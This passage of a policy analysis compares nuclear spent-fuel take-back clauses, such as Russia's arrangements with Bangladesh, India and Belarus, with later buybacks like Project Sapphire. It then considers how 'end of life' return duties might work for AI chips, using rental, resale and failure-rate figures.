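The science ministry told Begum in 2016 that Bangladesh chose Russia because no other country agreed to take the spent fuel. Bangladesh had signed five memoranda of understanding with France, the United States and China but gave Russia the deal. Osman also called Russia "the lone country" to make the offer.

The ministry had a motive for saying so at the time. It was facing questions about whether Russia would keep its promise, and stressing how much the promise had mattered to Bangladesh was a way of holding Russia to it. Russia also offered other things that Bangladesh badly needed. According to OSW, Rosatom succeeds abroad mainly because it can supply everything from design to fuel itself and because the Russian state lends most of the money. Western competitors have to assemble consortia and usually want the customer to share the cost.

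But financing doesn't fully explain the choice of Russia, because China had offered in 2008 to fund a plant at Rooppur, and South Korea had also offered financial and technical help. Take-back may well have decided the choice between otherwise comparable bids, even if it would not have been enough without a loan.

Bangladesh had good reasons to value a return clause. Its nuclear experience consisted of a small research reactor and radioactive sources used in medicine and industry. Its central waste store had collected about seven cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste. Topychkanov attended a seminar in Dhaka in February 2017 and found that people feared the spent fuel would stay in Bangladesh, and that most reacted badly to the idea. A government in that position gains politically from a return clause as soon as it signs one, many years before any fuel moves. This may also explain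 why Bangladesh accepted such vague terms.

### Buyers that keep their fuel

India took the opposite approach at Kudankulam, a plant in Tamil Nadu that it agreed to buy from the Soviet Union in 1988. The original deal evidently provided for the spent fuel to be sent back. India TV's *India has right to reprocess spent n-fuel, says Russia* reports that a supplementary agreement later relieved the Russian builders of responsibility for taking the fuel and gave India the right to reprocess it.

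The date of that change is uncertain. It may have come in a supplementary agreement of June 1998, mentioned by Enerdata, which revived the project after it had stalled for years. India had certainly secured the change by January 2007. Officials told domain-b that month, in *Indo-Russia pact covers reprocessing of spent fuel* (2007), that the Kudankulam agreement provided for a closed fuel cycle, in which a country reprocesses its spent fuel and uses what it recovers.

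By contrast, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russian-Indian agreement on Kudankulam* (2008) reported that Russia would apparently take back the fuel from four more reactors at the site. That plan, if it ever existed, doesn't seem to have lasted. The Hindu later reported a broader agreement that gave Russia's advance consent to Indian reprocessing and protected existing contracts and fuel supplies if either side ended the agreement. Each term addressed one of India's grievances over Tarapur, where the United States had withheld its consent to reprocessing and then cut off the fuel.

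Dropping the return clause pleased India and lost Russia little. India already had nuclear weapons, so recovering the plutonium would have done less for security than it would in a country without them. Dropping the clause also spared Russia from storing a large amount of spent fuel. Six VVER-1000 reactors, two of which are now connected to the grid, would together discharge about 120 tonnes a year at 70 percent output, which is roughly what Mayak normally reprocesses.

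China appears to keep the spent fuel from its Russian-designed reactors at Tianwan too, although the evidence is less direct. OSW reports that Chinese organisations fully control the plant, that China paid for it, and that China will make the fuel for the newest units under a Russian licence. A duty like Hungary's, which covers only Russian-made fuel, would not apply to those units. China is also a nuclear-armed state, and a buyer that can build most of a plant and make its fuel has little need for a supplier's help with the waste.

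The buyers most willing to return their spent fuel tend to be those least able to use it. Bangladesh has no reprocessing plant, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections since 2001. A return clause is still useful when the current government is unlikely to misuse the plutonium, because a clause that runs for 60 years also covers future governments. But suppliers can't count on buyers to volunteer, as Russia found with Iran.

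### Akkuyu, El Dabaa and Belarus

The World Nuclear Association describes sending all used fuel to Russia as standard Russian practice for countries like Bangladesh. Russia's arrangements with its other customers vary more than this implies.

At Akkuyu in Turkey, Rosatom is building four reactors that it will also own and operate. This removes most of Iran's old argument about who owns the fuel, at least if Rosatom's local company owns the fuel as well as the plant. But the company could still store the spent fuel on the Turkish coast for decades, still within reach of any future Turkish government that decided to seize the plutonium.

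Rosatom is building Egypt's El Dabaa plant under a construction contract. Rooppur and Bushehr have similar contracts, but their spent fuel terms came about in opposite ways, so the contract type is of very little help in predicting where Egypt's spent fuel will go. To be sure the fuel goes back, Egypt would need a specific obligation on Russia to take it, and Russia would need one on Egypt to return it.

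Belarus has a specific agreement with Russia on spent fuel, which the UN legal database FAOLEX summarises. The fuel goes to Russia for temporary storage and then reprocessing. Russia must then return radioactive waste with activity equivalent to the fuel's, calculated by a method the two countries must agree on before the first shipment. Belarus therefore postpones its waste problem for a long time, whereas Bangladesh may get rid of most of its own, depending on what "management of the product" means.

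A more serious weakness is that either government can terminate the Belarusian agreement, which has no end date, on one year's notice. Either could therefore cancel it while discharged fuel was still cooling. Unless other terms keep the obligations in force for fuel already in the pools, Belarus and Russia are each relying on the other to still want the arrangement. If the Rooppur agreement has a similar provision, the take-back promise is much weaker than Bangladesh's politicians have suggested.

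### Why other suppliers seldom offer it

The Bangladeshi ministry's account suggests that American, French and South Korean reactor companies can lose orders by leaving the spent fuel with the customer. They have rarely offered to take it permanently because their countries have nowhere acceptable to put it.

The United States tried for forty years to find a site for its own reactors' waste. Research on the chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, cost about $15 billion, according to Ramana and Mian. Nevadans objected, investigators found that rainwater was seeping down to the level where the waste would lie, and the Obama administration abandoned the project. American power plants still hold their own spent fuel. A president who offered to import Bangladesh's spent fuel would be asking a state to accept foreign waste before that state had accepted American waste.

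France has a large reprocessing industry and could treat a customer's fuel. But French law does not allow foreign waste to stay in France permanently, so the waste goes back to the customer, as in the reprocessing contracts described earlier. South Korea has neither a repository nor a commercial reprocessing plant, and it keeps its spent fuel at its own power stations.

Industry structure makes the problem worse. Rosatom is a state corporation that builds reactors, makes fuel and owns the plants that store and reprocess it, so it can offer all of these services together. A private American reactor company would need its government to promise storage, and successive administrations would have to keep that promise. The United States can also pursue its security aims more easily through consent rights, although these leave the customer with the spent fuel, as at Tarapur.

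Russia already has the storage sites, the reprocessing plant and a law that admits foreign fuel, so another 45 tonnes a year from Rooppur would be a modest addition. Slivyak complained that future Russian taxpayers would pay to manage this fuel. They may, and they have had little opportunity to refuse. Despite its ability to take back fuel, Rosatom had not signed a binding contract for a new foreign plant in the five years before OSW's January 2026 study. Take-back helps sell reactors to buyers who worry about the waste, but those buyers also need a loan and must be willing to depend on Russia for the life of the plant.

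## Whether return agreed at the sale beats buying back later

Russia obtained a return clause for the fuel at Bushehr and has apparently never used it. A government might therefore wonder whether such clauses are worth the trouble, or whether it could sell without conditions and buy the goods back if it ever needed to. The argument for agreeing on return at the sale rests on five premises:

1. The supplier's leverage over the buyer is greatest before delivery.
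2. A duty agreed early stops the holder from naming a price later.
3. The duty will still bind the holder when it falls due.
4. The supplier will then be able and willing to accept the goods.
5. The condition costs less in lost sales than a later purchase would cost.

The clause achieves nothing if the duty to return the goods has lapsed or the supplier refuses to take them back, however well the supplier negotiated. Misjudging leverage or lost sales usually does less damage, because it only makes the clause more expensive.

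### The hold-up problem

The worry about buying back later is about what economists call hold-up. One side of a deal comes to depend on the other, which uses that dependence to demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. But once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment by nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better to accept than to look elsewhere.

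The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available loses a lot if it can't print, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. If the two sides foresee this, they may spend money protecting themselves or not make the deal at all.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) makes the point more generally. Many bidders may compete for a contract at first, but once the winner and the customer have invested in things they can't use elsewhere, each is largely stuck with the other. He adds that all complex contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything. A contract can therefore reduce hold-up but seldom rules it out.

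Economists developed this theory for companies, and it fits spent fuel only loosely. A supplier that wants its fuel back may not have invested anything in getting it back. But only the holder can hand over that plutonium, and buying plutonium from somebody else would not make anyone safer, so the supplier is in much the same position as the owner of the press. Companies can also escape hold-up by merging, which Klein and colleagues expected them to do when the stakes were high. Governments can't merge, though a fuel lease does part of what a merger would.

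### When leverage is greatest

Before delivery, a supplier can refuse to hand over something the buyer wants, and it mainly risks losing the sale. After delivery, it has to offer something new or make a threat. Russia got Iran to sign the Bushehr protocol by withholding the first load of fuel.

But the buyer has the most leverage before it signs anything, when it can play suppliers off against one another, and much less after it has committed billions to a reactor that needs one company's fuel. Bangladesh discovered this when Russia asked for a separate spent fuel agreement after the construction contract. By Williamson's reasoning, a supplier might do better to raise the return of spent fuel after the buyer has committed.

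A supplier might add a return condition after the contract is signed, but it could not do so often. Klein and colleagues argue that companies keep most of their promises because breaking them would lose them future business, and a supplier known for adding conditions after the contract would put off its next customer. The tactic also works only while the supplier still has something to deliver. Its leverage over any particular load of fuel peaks just before delivery, but in a reactor project the best time to demand return may come years after the sale. A seller of goods that run for years without further supplies has no such later opportunity.

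### Who names the price

A holder with no duty to return the goods can ask for anything up to what their removal is worth to the government. Rival buyers can push the price up further. In 1990 the CIA set out with $10 million from Congress to buy back the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles it had given to Afghan fighters, and had to compete with arms dealers. If the holder agrees to a return price before it receives the goods, it can't later demand more because the government fears where they might end up.

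The protection depends on the terms, and even terms that look thorough can fail. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The exclusive deal reassured Fisher, which had to invest in special stamping machines, but it also gave Fisher room to overcharge General Motors. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other carmakers, and sent disputes to arbitration.

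Demand for closed cars then soared. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors thought it was overpaying, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924 and completed a merger in 1926. Ronald Coase, the economist whose work inspired this line of research, later disputed much of that history.

Less can go wrong with a return duty, because it covers the transfer of known goods rather than ten years of changing orders. It still needs a price, a date, a place and a payer. Even if one of these is missing, the parties start any dispute from an agreed duty to return the goods. Williamson takes from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn the idea of a contract as a framework, which rarely describes exactly how the parties work together but gives them something to appeal to when relations break down. A holder that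 must return the goods and disputes the freight charges has a weaker case than one with no duty to return them. But it can still gain by drawing out the dispute, so a missing date may do more harm than a missing price.

### Whether the duty lasts

Klein and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a promise. A court can enforce it, or the injured party can stop doing business with whoever broke it. The threat of lost business deters cheating only if that business is worth more than the cheat could gain by breaking the promise once. A reactor operator that will need fresh fuel for decades has a lot to lose if its supplier stops selling to it.

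Suing over a broken contract can take years and recover less than the contract promised. In the 1970s Westinghouse, the American reactor company, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, saying they had become commercially impossible to fulfil. Nearly three years later the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised. Those customers could at least sue, whereas a government whose customer is another state may have no court to turn to.

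The threat to stop business fails at the end of a reactor's life. Economists call this the last-period problem. If both sides can see it coming, the supplier can't rely on the buyer's good behaviour in the period before either. In theory the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the arrangement fails from the start. Klein and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an escrow agent, could hold something of value until both sides have met their obligations. A party that values its reputation in other dealings may also stay honest after this one ends.

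States' many other dealings with one another give the buyer a reason to comply, but they also give the supplier reasons not to insist. Russia, for example, had more reactors to sell to Iran. A single return at the end of a reactor's life is therefore unreliable. The buyer is much more likely to return the fuel if each load is due back within a few years, while it still needs the next delivery.

### Whether the supplier takes the goods

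Russia accepted thousands of tonnes of spent fuel from Ukraine, so a supplier with enough storage can honor a take-back clause for decades. But a Russian court stopped Hungary's shipments. A clause is also politically harder to keep than a buyback, because it commits future governments to take the goods back, while a government that proposes a buyback presumably wants them at that moment.

Even a willing government needs a secure store, legal authority and a local population that will put up with the shipment. If it has prepared none of these, it will lose time when the matter is urgent. A take-back clause gives it years of notice, though it may waste them, as the United States has largely done with its own spent fuel. So doubts about whether a return will be accepted weaken the case for clauses with distant dates, but they are not a strong reason to prefer buybacks.

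### What the condition costs in lost sales

A return requirement may not lose the supplier any sales, and may even win some, when the buyer wants its spent fuel taken away, as Bangladesh did. But a buyer that values the goods will want compensation for giving them up. In Klein and colleagues' analysis, the two sides don't make the deal if the payment needed to keep a party honest is too high.

A return condition may also drive away the buyers it was designed for, those that want to keep their plutonium. If nobody else will sell to them, the supplier loses revenue but the plutonium is never produced, which is good for security. If a rival will sell without the condition, the supplier loses both the sale and any say over the fuel. How much a supplier loses by requiring return therefore depends as much on other suppliers as on the buyer.

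A private exporter also has reason to lobby against a return clause, even when the added security is worth more than the lost sales, because the security benefits go to its government. This is less of a problem for Rosatom, which is state-owned.

Holders who expect the government to buy their goods later may keep goods they would otherwise have given up, or acquire more. American officials argued about this risk in 1994, when Kazakhstan offered to sell the United States enough uranium for at least 20 bombs.

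### Buying back, and Project Sapphire

A government can buy goods back when a danger appears, even if nobody foresaw it at the time of the sale, and it can recover goods that it or somebody else sold without conditions. It can also withhold payment until it has the goods, whereas a supplier that gives a discount for a return clause pays for a promise that the buyer may break.

Williamson argues, in his "remediableness" test, that policy analysts should judge an arrangement against alternatives that people could put in place, including the cost of doing so, rather than against an ideal. For goods already abroad without a return duty, a return clause agreed at the sale is no longer one of those alternatives.

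Project Sapphire is the best example of what a buyback can achieve. In November 1994 the United States flew highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. It was about 90 percent uranium-235, which made it usable in nuclear weapons. NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the quantity as 581 kg and reports expert estimates that it could have made 20–25 bombs.

The Soviet Union had sent the uranium to the Ulba plant, in eastern Kazakhstan, to make fuel for a secret class of submarines. The plant and the submarines belonged to the same country, so there was no sale in which to include a return clause. When the Soviet Union broke up, the uranium was left in a new country that had no use for it. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes a nearly bankrupt plant whose staff went months without pay. In September 1993, with approval from the top of the Kazakh government, the plant's director, Vitaly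 Mette, approached Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy.

Weber first visited the store with an American technical expert in March 1994. A padlock and one guard with a pistol protected it, he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*. The plant also contained empty canisters with Tehran addresses, which suggested that Iran might be a rival buyer. The Americans considered paying to guard the uranium where it was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) reports that they rejected this because the security would be expensive to install and maintain, and they could never be sure it was good enough.

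Kazakhstan gave up its leverage over the United States before it had settled the full price of its uranium. The Americans badly wanted the uranium and could get it only from Kazakhstan, and other countries were interested too. Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official who led the American team, recalled that the United States offered the uranium's market value and that Kazakhstan wanted more. One Kazakh official told him, "You're giving me what I already have." The Americans put together a further $20 million in aid, but according to Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, the talks that produced this package began in earnest only after the uranium had reached the United States.

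Neither government has published the total. NTI cites an estimate of $10–20 million in cash and goods, and Laumulin's *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (1995) gives $15–30 million. Time's *Arms Control* quotes a Pentagon source who put it at about $100 million, including aid. The estimates may differ partly because the United States expanded several existing programmes as part of the deal, and each source may have counted that aid differently. The lower estimates work out at $17,000–52,000 per kilogram. Even Time's figure is only about $172,000 per kilogram, or $5 million per bomb if the uranium was enough for 20. The operation cost another $7 million, though the Americans planned to recover some of the money by diluting the uranium and selling it as reactor fuel.

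NTI's list of the goods delivered as part of the payment by August 1997, nearly three years after the flights, includes 102 computers, 20 cameras, four buses and eight pursuit vehicles.

Kazakhstan probably settled for so little because it wanted a lasting relationship with the United States. Laumulin, a researcher at a Kazakh state institute, thought that the money was relatively small and that the government also wanted to prove its commitment to non-proliferation. Kassenova gives most of the credit to trust between the two governments. Kazakhstan still bargained hard for political and financial benefit, according to the Foreign Service Journal's 2022 review of her book on the country's nuclear inheritance. In Klein and colleagues' terms, future business with the United States was worth more to Kazakhstan than anything it could gain by holding out over one consignment.

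ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020), an account by a US diplomat who served in Kazakhstan, describes the United States as the main obstacle. The Department of Energy feared that paying for the uranium would create a market for such material. Weber answered that anyone selling it should come to the United States first. The law that funded the removal of Soviet weapons did not specifically authorize buying nuclear material and bringing it to the United States. The uranium was going to Tennessee in an election year, so the energy secretary had to brief local candidates and hope that none of them made an issue of it.

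The Americans also had to deal with Russia, which might have claimed the uranium. A junior official at Minatom asked for a share of the proceeds. Senior Russians were not interested, and Laumulin writes that Moscow had declined to buy the material, calling it "nuclear waste". The aircraft left on 20 and 21 November 1994, according to the National Security Archive (2014), about 14 months after Mette's first approach. During those months, anyone who got past the padlock might have stolen the uranium.

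Project Sapphire shows that a buyback can work quickly and cheaply when the seller is willing, but it is much weaker evidence about unwilling sellers. William Perry, the American defense secretary, said at the time that the conditions might have been unique. Iran's demand for payment over Bushehr is probably a better guide to ordinary bargaining. A government that wants plutonium for weapons may not sell it at any price.

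### A numerical comparison

A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. The numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that removing the goods is worth G = 100 to the supplier's government, and that the goods are worth v = 20 to their holder. A sale between them creates a gain of 80. If they split it evenly, the buyback price is:

20 + (100 − 20) ÷ 2 = 60

The government keeps the remaining 40. Because the buyback happens years after the original sale, the government counts each unit of later benefit as worth 0.8 today. There is also a 70 percent chance that the buyback succeeds, and the government pays nothing if it fails. The expected value of relying on a buyback is therefore:

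0.8 × 0.7 × (100 − 60) = 22.4

With a clause, the buyer knows that it will have to give up goods worth 20 to it later, or 16 in today's terms. Suppose the supplier has to cut its price by 16 to make up for this. If q is the chance that the return actually happens, the clause is worth:

0.8 × q × 100 − 16 = 80q − 16

This exceeds 22.4 only if q is greater than 0.48. The clause can fail about half the time and still match the buyback, because a successful return brings the government the full 100 instead of 40. But q is the probability that the holder is willing to send the goods and the supplier is willing to take them. If the two are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 69 percent for q to reach 0.48.

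The table changes one part of the story at a time.

| Assumption | Value of buyback | Value of clause | Clause wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 22.4 | 80q − 16 | 0.48 |
| Holder takes three-quarters of the gain (price 80) | 11.2 | 80q − 16 | 0.34 |
| Holder takes one-quarter of the gain (price 40) | 33.6 | 80q − 16 | 0.62 |
| Buyback has only a 30% chance of success | 9.6 | 80q − 16 | 0.32 |
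| Buyback is certain to succeed | 32 | 80q − 16 | 0.60 |
| Clause costs 40 because it loses sales | 22.4 | 80q − 40 | 0.78 |
| Goods are worth 60 to the holder (price 80) | 11.2 | 80q − 48 | 0.74 |
| Holder would pay 20 to be rid of the goods (price 40) | 33.6 | 80q + 16 | 0.22 |

A return clause works best when the holder sees the goods as a burden, as a reactor operator with a full spent fuel pool might. It works much worse when the goods are still useful, because the buyer wants more compensation at the sale. Useful goods also cost more to buy back later, but that only partly offsets the higher cost of the clause.

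A buyback is hard to beat when the holder is as accommodating as Kazakhstan. If the buyback is certain to succeed and the holder takes only a quarter of the gain, the buyback is worth 48, and the return clause is better only if q is above 0.80.

The starting case also assumes that the government is sure to want the goods back. Suppose instead that it will want them with probability r, but has to give the discount of 16 on every sale. A clause that never fails is then worth 80r − 16, and the buyback is worth 22.4r. If r is below about 0.28, even a clause that never fails is worth less than the buyback, because the government can wait to arrange a buyback until it knows it needs the goods.

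There is a further complication if the buyer foresees the buyback. Without a clause, it can expect a 70 percent chance of selling for 60 and a 30 percent chance of keeping goods worth 20:

0.8 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20) = 38.4

A buyer that accepts a clause gives up the chance to sell the goods back later and keeps them only if the return fails, which is worth 16 × (1 − q). It will therefore want compensation of 22.4 + 16q, not 16. The clause is then worth 64q − 22.4 to the government, which exceeds the buyback's 22.4 only if q is greater than 0.70, the buyback's own chance of success. So if buyers are shrewd enough to demand full compensation, an early clause loses most of its bargaining advantage and is better than a buyback only if it makes removal more likely.

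Few buyers of reactor fuel seem to have thought this way, so the true threshold for fuel is probably lower. Real clauses may or may not reach it. At Bushehr q appears to be zero so far, but at Loviisa it was high until Finland ended the shipments. The model also treats a return that comes 20 years late as either a success or a failure, when it is partly both.

### A clause with a payment attached

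A government can combine the two approaches by making return a condition of the sale and promising a fixed payment when the goods come back. The buyer then has a duty and a financial reason to return them, and the government pays only if the buyer does.

Suppose that the payment is 20, which just covers what the goods are worth to the holder, and that the buyer therefore wants no discount at the sale. The arrangement is worth:

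0.8 × q × (100 − 20) = 64q

A clause with a payment beats the buyback if q exceeds 0.35, compared with 0.48 for the clause with a discount. If the payment is 30, which gives the holder a small profit, the clause is worth 56q and beats the buyback if q exceeds 0.40.

An agreed return is weak where the holder may break its promise in the hope of a better offer. When the return falls due, a holder that refuses has a 70 percent chance of selling for 60 and a 30 percent chance of keeping goods worth 20, so refusing is worth 48 on average. A payment of 30 falls 18 short of that. The government could close the gap by making refusal cost the holder at least 18, for example through the loss of future supplies or of a refundable deposit. It could also pay 48 instead of 30. The agreement would then be worth 41.6q, which would still beat the buyback if q exceeded 0.54. The higher payment should also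 raise q, because the holder would no longer gain by waiting.

The government could also announce that it will never pay more than the agreed sum to a holder that breaks its promise. This would cost nothing if holders believed it, but they might not, because a government that learned of 600 kg of bomb-grade uranium behind a padlock would probably pay the higher price anyway. A penalty that takes effect without a new political decision is more convincing. The escrow agent that Klein and colleagues suggest could hold both the government's payment and the buyer's security.

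Setting the money aside in advance also helps the supplier keep its side of the promise. If the fund covers transport and storage as well as the payment to the holder, a later government can't refuse the goods for lack of budget, though it could still refuse for other reasons. Sokolski's plan for Bushehr, which sets a fixed date and has a Gulf state pay, would combine a duty and a payment in roughly this way. But Iran would have to agree to the new terms, and because it already has the fuel, it would not be under pressure from a pending delivery.

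## What end of life means for an AI chip

Operators remove reactor fuel from the core on a schedule, so a take-back clause can apply to fuel that would be removed anyway. An AI chip has no comparable removal date, because it does the same calculations in its sixth year as in its first and stays in use until it breaks or its owner finds a better use for the electricity. A license that required return at "end of life" would therefore have to define the term, and under some definitions almost no chips would be returned.

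### Spent fuel and old chips compared

| | Spent fuel | An old AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Does the holder want to be rid of it? | Usually, once the pool fills up | Rarely, while it earns more than it costs to run |
| What can it still do? | Nothing dangerous by design until somebody reprocesses it | Everything it could do when new |
| How easily can someone hide or move it? | With great difficulty, in casks of over 100 tonnes | Easily, since a server fits on a pallet |
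| Can inspectors identify each unit? | Yes, they count and seal the assemblies | Yes, by serial number, if they can find it |
| Does the holder need the supplier's next delivery? | Yes, to keep the reactor running | Only to expand or modernize |

The holder's wishes matter most. A chip owner is more like Iran, which expected to be paid for its spent fuel, than Bulgaria, which paid to be rid of it. Unlike Iran, though, the chip owner can point to real buyers.

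A data center with limited electricity can face the same kind of problem as a nuclear plant with a full storage pool. Newer chips would do more with the power that the old ones use, so the owner may want to remove the old ones. A plant that runs out of space returns its spent fuel to the supplier because, as in Bulgaria's case, nobody else is bidding for it. Old chips can still be used at another site, so the data center's owner will sell them to whoever pays most.

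The supplier also has less leverage over a chip owner than over a reactor operator. A reactor eventually stops without fresh fuel, while a data center without new chips keeps running at the same capacity. The threat to withhold deliveries should therefore work best on a cloud company that fears falling behind its competitors.

Software gives the supplier a little more influence. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Nvidia dropped support for its V100 generation in new versions of its programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells.) Owners can keep using the older versions, so the change makes an old chip less convenient but doesn't disable it.

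### What an old chip is worth

An owner will keep a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, rented for $4.10 an hour when new and now brings in $1.02–1.58, by Zeoli's figures. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

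Rents for the H100, which succeeded the A100 in 2022, have fluctuated more. They exceeded $8 an hour in mid-2023, but one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. That December, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* took low rents as a sign of weak second-hand demand. An earlier CITP piece, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, had put a chip's useful life at one to three years. Rents then rose. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

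The recovery in rents may not last. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60 percent over the past year, but mentioned tight credit as a possible cause. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may be renting old ones instead. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Even so, an A100's rent would have to fall by more than half before its owner would do better to shut it down.

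Resale prices are harder to pin down, because most published figures are asking prices. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, collected these:

| Chip | Year of launch | Asking price, used or refurbished |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $800–1,200 |
| A100, smaller version | 2020 | $2,000–7,800 |
| A100, larger version | 2020 | $7,000–9,500 |
| H100 | 2022 | $15,000–28,000 |

The seller estimates that the H100 range is 60–70 percent of the price of a new one. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) ("GPUs no longer depreciate, they appreciate") cites the data company Silicon Data as finding that used B200s, which are newer than the H100, sell for 158 percent of their original price.

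The H100 range comes from Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used chips in July 2026 and whose chief executive also founded Silicon Data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Both companies benefit if people believe that old chips hold their value, so these numbers call for some caution. But rental prices broadly support the numbers, and Compute Exchange reports requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips.

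At those prices, a government that wanted to buy back 100,000 used H100s would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, plus any premium the owners could negotiate. A return duty would avoid that bill, but the original buyers would want a discount when they bought the chips. In the earlier numerical comparison, a return clause on goods their holder still valued needed a 74 percent chance of success to beat a buyback, and a working chip is much closer to that case than spent fuel is.

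### Physical failure

The nearest thing to a natural end of life is a breakdown that nobody can repair, but this happens to few chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days:

A100: 4 ÷ (448 × 895/365) = 0.36 percent a year

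H100: 2 ÷ (608 × 146/365) = 0.82 percent a year

At those rates, 2 to 4 percent of the chips would fail within five years. The H100 figure is based on only two chips, and Delta's chips were in use only about half the time.

People often quote much higher failure rates, partly because they confuse errors with breakdowns. Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors but only four replacements. A restart or a software fix could clear most of the errors. Zeoli makes the same point about a widely quoted rate of 9 percent a year, which is based on the interruptions Meta counted while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

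The GPUs in an older machine, the Titan supercomputer, did much worse. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, and its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a study cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, which suggests that the original units had a fault. Titan is a poor guide to current chips, but it shows that one bad design can make a forecast of chip lifespan wrong.

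A duty to return chips when they fail would thus bring back only the few percent that no longer work. It would still help in keeping count, because an owner that has to hand over its failed chips can't explain missing ones by claiming that they broke.

### Removal from service

A license could instead require return when the owner permanently removes a chip from the data center the government approved it for. This is the closest equivalent to unloading fuel from a reactor, but the return would come late. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, a chip from 2016, in September 2026. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies had dropped the older K80 after about seven. According to Zeoli, none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. The software engineer Sean Goedecke recounts that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026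 that the business had never retired an A100 server.

The owner also controls the timing of a return. Article 5 of the Russian-Iranian agreement lets the plant operator decide how long spent fuel cools, and a chip owner could similarly delay by keeping old machines plugged in and calling them reserves. Officials would then have to decide how little use counts as retirement. Repairs create the opposite problem, because a chip may be out of service for a week without having reached the end of its life.

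This trigger does cover resale, when a chip passes from an owner the government knows to one it may not. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements already forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, and that operators rarely move a rack of servers once it is installed. These loans could also interfere with a return duty, because a lender that accepted the chips as security would not want them to go back to the manufacturer before the loan was repaid.

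### Replacement by a newer chip

"Replacement" could mean that a successor has gone on sale. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so buyers would have to return chips that were still close to their peak value. Nvidia would also control when chips were due back, and each launch would oblige its customers to buy again, so no buyer with an alternative would agree to these terms.

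End of life could also mean that the owner has received new chips to do the old ones' work. Old chips would then go out as new ones came in, as fuel does at a reactor, and the supplier could withhold the next delivery if the old chips weren't returned. But owners in a growing market mostly add chips, so an owner that kept every chip could truthfully report that it had replaced none. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("Nvidia's older H100 becomes scarce too"), reported that in September an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, which is a good reason to run both.

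A government could get around this by requiring the return of older computing power, regardless of how the owner classified it, in a set ratio to each large delivery. This would give the government leverage to enforce returns, but only while the owner kept ordering.

### A fixed date

A calendar date is the only one of these triggers that neither the owner nor the manufacturer can move. Officials don't have to judge whether a chip is idle or obsolete, and an owner that misses the date is plainly in breach. At Bushehr, by contrast, nobody can yet show that Iran or Russia is in breach. The drawback of a fixed date is that the owner has to give up a working machine.

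If a license tied end of life to a chip's accounting lifetime, the owner would control the timing, because companies choose their own accounting periods. Laurent reports that Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its equipment from six years to five in 2025. Investors dispute these lifetimes. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The dispute is about when to record a cost, and an A100 still computes after its book value reaches zero.

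Loan terms may be a better guide to how early a return date buyers could tolerate. Zeoli writes that lenders expect repayment of chip-backed loans over three to five years. A return date before the loan is repaid would take away the lender's collateral, which would raise the cost of borrowing or stop the purchase.

The best definition would probably make return due on a fixed date, or earlier if the chip failed or the owner wanted to dispose of it. Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that recovers used hardware, argues in Vincent (2026), *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, that operators should plan a chip's next life before they first install it. Li has a commercial interest in this advice, but her reasoning also applies to a government that wants to influence where the chip goes.

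### How much a late return would recover

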